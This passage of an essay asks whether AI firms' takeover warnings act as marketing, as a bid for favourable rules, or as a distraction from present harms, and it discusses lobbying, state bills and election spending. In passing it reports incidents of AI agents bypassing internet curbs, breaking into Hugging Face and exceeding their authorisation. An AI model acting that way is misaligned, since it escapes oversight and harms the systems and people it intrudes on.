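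Critics have a better argument about timing. Evan Hubinger published his estimate of the chance of extinction weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, in an offering that might value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. But Hubinger was replying to Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and was no longer helping it sell anything. Estimates like Hubinger's had also been public for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who has no publicly known shares in Anthropic, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent.

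Altman's record fits the marketing claim more closely. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum debate argued that his actions looked like those of someone who exaggerated existential risk to win funding and support, then played it down when safety became less profitable. The essayist largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015, soon after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared. If he was sincere then, he might have changed his mind as he learned more about the technology, or as he gained more incentive to change it.

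By April 2026, Olson thought talk of existential risk had gone out of fashion among executives, who now warned about lost jobs and cyberattacks. Amodei had said in January that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. These warnings relate most directly to what the companies sell, since an employer may well want software that can do an office job. Talk of takeover became prominent again in September, after the summer's break-ins. The companies had wanted investors' money all year, so the break-ins explain the change better than the need for money.

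### Share offerings

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the main risks to investors. These disclosures are weak evidence about marketing, for the same reasons that annual reports are a poor guide to what executives believe. To show that takeover fears help sell shares, critics would need evidence that companies or their bankers presented the danger as a reason to buy, or that investors paid more because of it.

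Years ago, in a notice to investors in its for-profit company, OpenAI advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with artificial general intelligence. OpenAI was warning investors that they might lose everything, but it was also making them a very large promise, that it might build something powerful enough to make money obsolete.

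Anthropic completed a record share sale in November, two months after Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei gave their warnings. The warnings evidently did not frighten investors away. They may have helped Anthropic raise the money, or it may have done so despite them. There is no good way to tell without comparing it to a similar company that gave no such warnings.

### What the warnings cost

The newsletter Big Technology argues that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians responded to the September warnings by calling for hearings and for pauses in building data centres. The companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations, and the newsletter suggests the alarm could make investors less keen on their share sales. Hajdari (2026), in *A gamble with our lives*, reported a new push in Congress to ban superintelligent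 AI, a risk that ordinary advertising doesn't carry.

The reaction puts companies in an awkward position. Axios observed that many Americans who hear that AI will transform their lives look at their chatbot and wonder what the fuss is about. If they hear that AI will become vastly more powerful and dangerous, they ask why companies are racing to build it. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* says that founders now seem baffled that people believe them.

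Amodei discussed the loss of trust in August, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026). Some people had advised Anthropic to run a glossy, positive campaign, but he thought talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché that most people considered deceptive, and that only "actually curing cancer" would work. He accepted that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, and called this a better criticism than complaints about their messaging. The advice he rejected suggests that some people who wished Anthropic well thought its gloomy message was bad for business.

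These harms don't refute the marketing claim as thoroughly as Big Technology suggests, because the company that issues a warning suffers only part of them. Public distrust of AI hurts Nvidia, Meta and everyone else who sells it, while a reputation for candour may benefit Anthropic alone. A warning could therefore reduce demand for AI as a whole and still help the company that issued it win customers from competitors. Huang's irritation would make sense if he thinks other companies are gaining a good reputation through warnings that also hurt Nvidia.

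### Pauses and a dropped pledge

Companies' actions when safety gets in the way of business are better evidence of their motives than their speeches. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepared its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

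OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI takes misbehaving models seriously, since a company that only pretended to worry would be unlikely to give its competitors this much time. They are weaker evidence that its leaders fear a takeover, because OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its agents had broken into another company, which exposed it to lawsuits and investigations, and few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that danger doesn't always help sell a product, because in this case it was a defect that made the model harder to sell.

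The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's record. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which helped to distinguish it from OpenAI. In February 2026 it removed the pledge from its safety policy and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic got credit for the promise while it was easy to keep, and withdrew it when that might have changed.

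Anthropic can defend dropping the pledge by pointing to less careful rivals, an argument that was part of the reason for its founding. A company interested only in its image might also have kept the pledge and quietly interpreted it loosely, instead of dropping it publicly and taking the criticism. Even so, the change shows that Anthropic will accept more risk when competitors are close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Its later decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is better evidence of concern than another essay would have been, but the pledge it dropped was a much larger commitment.

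### Sincere and profitable

Several of the best-known proponents of the claim that takeover warnings are marketing don't accuse anyone of lying. Jacobin accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing", and he expected the warnings to make businesses, schools and governments afraid of being left behind. He still thought most signatories of the one-sentence statement on extinction were genuinely concerned. Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and Serazio replied that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it.

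Sincere fear can become profitable because the fear and the sales pitch both assume that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful. Founders who believe this can pitch investors more convincingly than people who expect a modest improvement in office software. Investors can believe in AI's power without sharing the fear. Over time, money goes to people who are both excited and frightened, even if none of them faked their fear to please an investor.

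Fear of an AI takeover can even become a reason to build AI. The argument is that if someone is going to create a dangerous technology anyway, it had better be careful people. Jacobin sees this as how believers justify continuing their work despite the odds they give for disaster. The argument may be right, but anyone who earns a fortune by accepting it has reason to examine it less critically. Profit can influence which dangers even a sincere executive talks about and which remedies the executive finds reasonable.

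Whether takeover warnings help companies make money doesn't show whether the danger is real. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, says that questions about motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave" (If Anyone Builds It). Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell too, but the warnings began before there was much AI to sell. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, the Irish writer Mark O'Connell recalls hearing them more than a decade ago, when AI was still "basically an abstract notion", and not believing them (O'Connell, 2026).

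If Anyone Builds It also says that its authors told Altman and Musk beforehand that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. It says they also advised Amodei, before he joined the company, against his push to build ever larger models. All three went ahead because they accepted that AI might become dangerously powerful and concluded that they should be the ones to build it.

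## Do companies use takeover warnings to win rules that favour them?

Even if a takeover warning doesn't sell any software, a company could benefit from it if it persuades a government to hold back competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry, or some of the companies in it, shapes regulation for its own benefit. The accusation that AI companies are doing this fits Sam Altman's 2023 proposal to license powerful models well, but it fits most of their lobbying since then poorly, because they were trying to weaken or avoid rules. Anthropic, the usual target of the accusation, has backed laws that bind it and exempt small competitors, though some of its other proposals could benefit it.

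### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now associate him with the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in his 1971 paper.

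Stigler argued that a powerful industry would rather have the government control entry than give it cash, because a subsidy attracts new companies that want a share of it, while entry controls keep them out. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. An industry can also use rules against a rival technology. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

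The words "as a rule" go too far, and ProMarket, an online magazine about competition, puts this first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, in which a rule can make people safer and still burden small companies more than large ones. For example, large drug makers can more easily afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective. The costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many small American banks out of business.

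Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how such rules win support. Baptists want the law to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking. Bootleggers want the same law because it shuts their competitors for the day. When Yandle reviewed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would get rid of costly rules.

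As with marketing, takeover warnings can help a company win favourable rules even if nobody is lying. There is evidence that Dario Amodei and many of his employees really do fear a takeover, but to judge whether Anthropic would gain from the rules they support, we have to look at the rules themselves.

Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a commentary hostile to the AI companies, gives an older example. Chicago's large meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to Europe. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public, and Congress extended the inspections to smaller competitors. The large packers also persuaded Congress to keep paying the inspectors. They benefited from the law even though the public's disgust was genuine.

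### The accusers and the accused

Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI is an existential risk, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a cartel of government-approved AI suppliers. He added that people whose universities or think tanks pay them to attack AI are probably bootleggers too. That stretches the idea, because a salary for studying a danger doesn't protect anyone from competition.

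A month later Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies wanted a barrier that would force every AI business to have "fleets of lawyers". His firm declined to say which companies he meant (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). Andreessen sat on Meta's board at the time.

Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng made a similar charge that October, saying that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) also includes two replies. Elon Musk wrote that the risk came from giant computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". Geoffrey Hinton wrote that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His departure is good evidence that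 big companies did not invent the fear, though some may still use it.

Ng later listed other incentives for alarm in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, including the chance to sell compliance services once a law passes. But he cautioned that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and said he preferred to argue about what a policy would do.

On 14 October 2025, while he still worked at the White House, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according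 to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* that Anthropic backed California's SB 53, an AI transparency law, only because Congress had not acted. He thought simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone, and compared such rules to the labels on food and medicine.

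A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a longer reply. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that he wanted "policy over politics". Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that damaging startups would make no sense for Anthropic because it works with tens of thousands of them.

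The point about customers is only partly convincing. Anthropic earns money from startups that build apps on Claude but competes with startups that train their own models, so it could profit if there were many app makers and few model makers. The exemption is a better answer because it protects both kinds of startup.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. An investor, Gavin Baker, had claimed on a podcast that Amodei once said Anthropic might end up as the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Sacks warned that an AI regulator would create long queues for approval, like the state offices that issue American driving licences, and would handicap the United States against China.

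Amodei replied that people in Silicon Valley treat regulation and regulatory capture as the same thing, while many others see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports Sacks's answer that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want.

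Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He accepts that food safety rules are probably easier for large restaurant chains to follow, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Whether AI rules would leave as much competition depends on what they cost and who has to pay.

### A rule that costs $10 million

Suppose, for illustration, that a law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on audits, lawyers and paperwork. That is about 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $47 billion, roughly the rate Anthropic had reached in May 2026, and 10 per cent for a company with revenue of $100 million. The smaller company might stop training models because of an expense that would barely affect the larger one.

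If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, as SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315 do, the small company pays nothing. A lesser problem remains for companies that have just crossed the threshold. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million has to pay $10 million, or about 2 per cent of its revenue, which is more than 90 times the share paid by its competitor with $47 billion in revenue. Lawmakers could make the increase more gradual by phasing in the requirements.

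A fixed threshold for computing power has a different weakness, because it covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would class any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

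He could be right. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in six years, and many more companies could afford one. But the flaw could have an innocent explanation. Yandle observed that regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. SB 53 avoids most of the problem by combining a computing threshold with a revenue threshold.

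An exemption for small companies is not proof of good intentions either. Stigler noticed that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Politicians tend to protect small businesses, so Anthropic may have proposed an exemption that SB 53 would have needed to pass anyway.

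Fixed costs would also do little to protect Anthropic from its main competitors, because Google, OpenAI and Meta can all afford $10 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which supports Sacks, says Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, while Anthropic had never made an annual profit.

Rules that delay powerful models could cost the leading companies far more than paperwork does. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by a tenth at the company that takes in $47 billion a year, but safety tests delay its release by 60 days. The company would lose about $770 million in revenue. It would lose less if its main competitors had to wait too, since its customers would have nowhere better to go, but an exempt company could use the time to catch up.

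Townhall objects that audits cost a company about the same however much harm its products do, whereas the cost of lawsuits rises with the harm. In his September essay, Amodei asked for audits but did not mention product liability. His November proposals partly addressed the objection by leaving companies open to lawsuits.

### Open-weight models

When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's parameters so anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta and several Chinese companies have released such models. A business that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI for each use.

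A $500 million revenue threshold would protect a university or small startup that releases open-weight models, but not Meta, whose revenue is far higher. Some requirements are also impossible for open-weight developers to meet. An early version of California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which nobody can do once other people have copies. Legislators later limited the requirement to copies that the developer controls.

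Restrictions on open-weight models can serve both safety and profit. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it or monitor its use, so someone who fears loss of control has good reason to want tests before publication. A company that sells access to a closed model also has good reason to want fewer free alternatives. Andreessen and Ng were right to concentrate on open models, because a self-interested proposal to restrict them would look just like a sincere one.

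Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models". He supports testing them as they approach the frontier, and thinks lighter requirements for less advanced models could help open developers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power*. He also argues that open models don't spread power as widely as their supporters hope, because running them still takes a lot of computing power.

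Townhall estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A company that far behind might escape the tests if the rules applied only to the most advanced models at any time, but it would soon face them under a fixed threshold. A closed model that did badly could still be sold with filters and monitoring. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a bad result might prevent its release altogether. The same result could therefore stop Meta from releasing a model but only require Anthropic to do some extra engineering.

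Anthropic has also complained to the US government that Alibaba, a Chinese company, used systematic prompts to extract information from Claude for its own AI tools. Some researchers suspect that Anthropic's real aim is a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which would leave many American businesses needing a replacement. If they are right, Anthropic is seeking protection from competitors through a complaint about copying, which doesn't depend on fear of a takeover.

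### What the companies lobbied for

A company that captures regulation supports rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. The table compares this with ordinary resistance, in which a company tries to avoid or soften rules, and with cases where a company backed something probably bad for its business.

| Measure | Company | What it did or stood to gain | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
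| Licences for powerful models, May 2023 | OpenAI | Proposed them | Capture |
| EU AI Act, 2022–2023 | OpenAI | Lobbied for lighter treatment of general models | Resistance |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta | Opposed it | Resistance |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic | Won changes, then cautiously favoured it | Resistance at first, then against its interest |
| Federal pre-emption of state laws, 2025 | OpenAI | Asked for relief from state laws | Resistance |
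| Federal pre-emption of state laws, 2025 | Anthropic | Opposed a ten-year freeze on state laws | Against its interest |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | Supported it | Slightly against its interest |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | OpenAI | Accepted it after it passed | Mild resistance |
| California's SB 813, introduced 2025 | Any certified developer | Would have gained a defence in some lawsuits | Would suit capture |
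| Mandatory national rules, September 2026 | OpenAI | Called for them | Unclear without the details |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Signed it | Mostly resistance |

A licence is the clearest example of the control over entry that Stigler described. Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license models above a certain scale and be able to revoke those licences. He also said he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source projects, and a high threshold could have exempted them. But OpenAI had the leading model, and the agency would have decided when competitors could release one to match it. The proposal did not become law, and by 2025 Altman had turned against compulsory approval, so even if he had wanted licensing to protect OpenAI from competition, the company never got that protection.

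OpenAI was more cautious about regulation in Europe. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials the year before, telling them that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not a high-risk system in itself and that general-purpose models should not automatically face the AI Act's strictest requirements. Playing down the risk of its own product does not fit well with trying to frighten governments into heavy regulation. But Altman's licences would have applied mainly to future models, while the European rules threatened products OpenAI was already selling. A company can sincerely fear its future products and still oppose rules on its present ones, though both positions also serve its interests.

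SB 1047 was a better test of whether the companies meant their warnings because it dealt directly with catastrophic harm. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded most startups. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the matter. Anthropic objected to provisions that would have let the state act before any harm occurred. After legislators changed the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

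Anthropic helped to weaken the bill before giving it lukewarm support, as regulated companies often do. But the law it came to favour would still have bound Anthropic and exempted small competitors, so it would have done little to keep them out of the market. Ng accused a prominent backer of the bill of a conflict of interest over a business that could help companies comply with it.

Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly supported SB 53 before it became law in September 2025, The Decoder reports. OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with" the law, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic already published such a document, so its support was a small concession at most, and the law made less open competitors do the same. However, the law did nothing to keep startups out.

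The companies differed most clearly over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Trump's supporters in Congress then proposed freezing state regulation of AI for ten years. In June Amodei argued in The New York Times that Congress should write transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the freeze in July.

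The freeze would have saved Anthropic the cost of complying with different laws in different states, so opposing it went against the company's most obvious interest. Clark said a single federal standard would be better than separate state laws, but he did not expect Congress to pass one quickly.

Malone News reports that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026 and endorsed four pending California bills. He did so seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in and five days after members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. A company that expects regulation has good reason to help write it. Lehane's proposal would also serve the campaign for pre-emption if national rules replaced state laws, though his support for the California bills doesn't fit that aim well.

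### Audits, accords and cartels

Some proposals could help established companies without stopping anyone from entering the industry. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private organisations certify AI developers' safety practices and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Large companies could afford certification more easily and have more to lose in court, so the bill offered them more than SB 53 did, regardless of who wanted it to pass.

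The Tribune reports that Amodei also supports Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body resembling FINRA. FINRA is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. A regulator that depends on fees from the companies it regulates has reason to keep them happy, even if its inspectors are excellent.

Critics have similar doubts about the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies. Sacks wrote that METR, Amodei's example of a suitable group, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". His complaint doesn't prove that METR would go easy on Anthropic, but it is a good reason for the government to choose and pay the evaluators itself, which would remove much of the conflict of interest.

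Sacks objected even more strongly to Amodei's request for government help with competition law, telling the companies to stop pretending they needed it "so you can form a cartel". A coordinated slowdown could save the leading companies money, because each now spends heavily to keep up with the others. They could also sell their existing models for longer before a competitor overtook them. This is a stronger argument for capture than the cost of audits. But a slowdown that exempted less advanced companies would let them catch up. Amodei's November proposals would also give the government power to block the leading companies' own models, which companies trying to limit competition would be unlikely to request.

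On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The Accord doesn't stop new companies from building AI, so it is a poor example of capture. It is closer to ordinary resistance to regulation, because a voluntary promise can make a binding law seem less necessary. Nvidia and Meta signed it although their leaders have dismissed talk of doomsday, so a company doesn't have to fear a takeover to find such a promise useful. Anthropic did not treat it as a substitute for legislation, since Amodei asked for binding American rules two months later.

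### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their executives also spent heavily on the lawmakers who would write the rules. Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation instead of state laws. Public First, which includes Public First Action, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its founders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Meta has its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation.

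The fundraising figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published just after the November elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half of the funds raised |
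| Funds raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Some of these figures come from the groups themselves. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $12.5 million each that year. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), they gave $116 million across the whole election, mostly to help Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million.

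Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Days before the election, Anthropic also gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts in California. A party spokeswoman said the money would help elect Democrats at every level and defeat a ballot measure that Trump supported (Attack of the Fanboy, 2026, *Anthropic's $900,000 California Democrats donation explained*). The California donation looks more like an attempt to buy goodwill in the company's home state than a campaign for AI safety.

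The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Many OpenAI employees were angry about the role their president, Greg Brockman, played in the campaign, and he withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give.

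Leading the Future's higher success rate isn't good evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. One exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a related committee spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

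Political spending did not always win a candidate's agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulation. Its early advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, focused on technology investment and beating China, and did not mention AI directly.

Anthropic has given Public First about $40 million, which is less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the rate it had reached in May. A cynical company could afford that as easily as a sincere one, so the size of the gift is weak evidence of motive. The laws Public First wants are better evidence. It plans to press Congress in 2027 for federal rules that leave states free to add their own, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). Anthropic would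 then have to obey more laws in more states, while its small competitors would be exempt if those laws kept their exemptions for small companies.

Leading the Future is better described as ordinary resistance to regulation than as capture. *The Precautionary Empire*, published by Andreessen's firm a16z, justifies the firm's political spending as a defence of new companies against established ones that hide behind safety campaigns. Yet one of Leading the Future's largest donors is the president of OpenAI, one of the most established AI companies. Stigler would also count a weak federal law that blocks stricter state laws as regulation acquired by the industry. Andreessen's argument about bootleggers therefore applies to the campaign he helps to fund.

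That campaign still had $30 million after the election, and it has an easier task than Public First because opponents of a federal law need to stop it at only one stage. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive any presidential veto.

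## Do takeover warnings draw attention away from present harms?

AI companies could also benefit if governments regulated the wrong danger. Many researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions say that takeover warnings use up attention and money that should go to the harm AI already does. This claim is central to their long quarrel with people who warn of takeover. Experiments on members of the public have found little sign of distraction. But the claim is mostly about governments and funders, and no known study has gathered the data needed to test whether the warnings distract them.

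### "Active harms"

Within days of the 2023 pause letter, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues published a reply through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They objected that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking other people's data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They called for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products produce.

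The pause letter supported its case by citing a well-known paper that Margaret Mitchell had written with Gebru and Bender. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that being able to overlook "active harms" is a privilege not everyone has. She then worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into three years later.

Gebru and her colleagues exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. It mentioned propaganda, and they agreed with its proposal to mark synthetic media. But its main demand was a pause in training more powerful models, which would have left every existing system in use.

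Critics of takeover warnings were worried about blame as well as attention. If people think an AI system has a mind, they may hold it responsible for damage that its builders caused. That can happen, but calling a system autonomous doesn't have to excuse anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, while people still design it, set its limits and decide where to use it.

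*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, also argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It added that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, suspects a deliberate strategy. In April 2026 he argued that AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks so that current ones seem smaller. He compares this to the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, which he says Elon Musk promoted in 2013 to block a plan for high-speed trains in California. He thinks AI executives probably saw how powerful talk of existential risk was and kept using it,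 rather than agreeing on the strategy in a secret meeting.

The distraction claim is true only if the warnings make people pay more attention to takeover and, because attention is limited, less to present harms. The accusation against the companies also requires that they benefit from this neglect. Each of these conditions could hold for a government but not for a newspaper reader.

### Two camps

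*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that researchers of present harms and researchers of AI takeover make about each other. Researchers of present harms accuse takeover researchers of elitism, arguing that wealthy people are unlikely to suffer from AI until everyone else has. They also say that takeover researchers are better organised, recruit more students and have placed more sympathisers in government. Takeover researchers dispute that they have taken anyone's resources. Some compare working only on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, and they resent critics who call them pseudo-religious instead of answering their arguments. The quarrel is bitter enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals.

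They consider both stereotypes inaccurate, since many researchers hold views from each camp. Researchers still disagree about how likely AI is to escape control, and people who disagree about that will usually disagree about funding and urgency too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI. Another thought the biggest risk was that people dismiss catastrophe as impossible.

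A risk can be important without being urgent. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, noted that war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat and asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing. If the executives who signed the statement thought existing systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments.

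Price (2024), a philosopher, answers the Nature editorial in *Big bang, low bar* with the risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and treats that as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could end the species. On that view, even someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely should want somebody to work on preventing it. But the principle doesn't determine how many people should do this work, or whether they should come from teams that now investigate biased hiring software. Price accepts that time and money are finite, and recommends that researchers and governments deal with both kinds of risk together.

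### What five headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

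Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about AI's immediate harms to society, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

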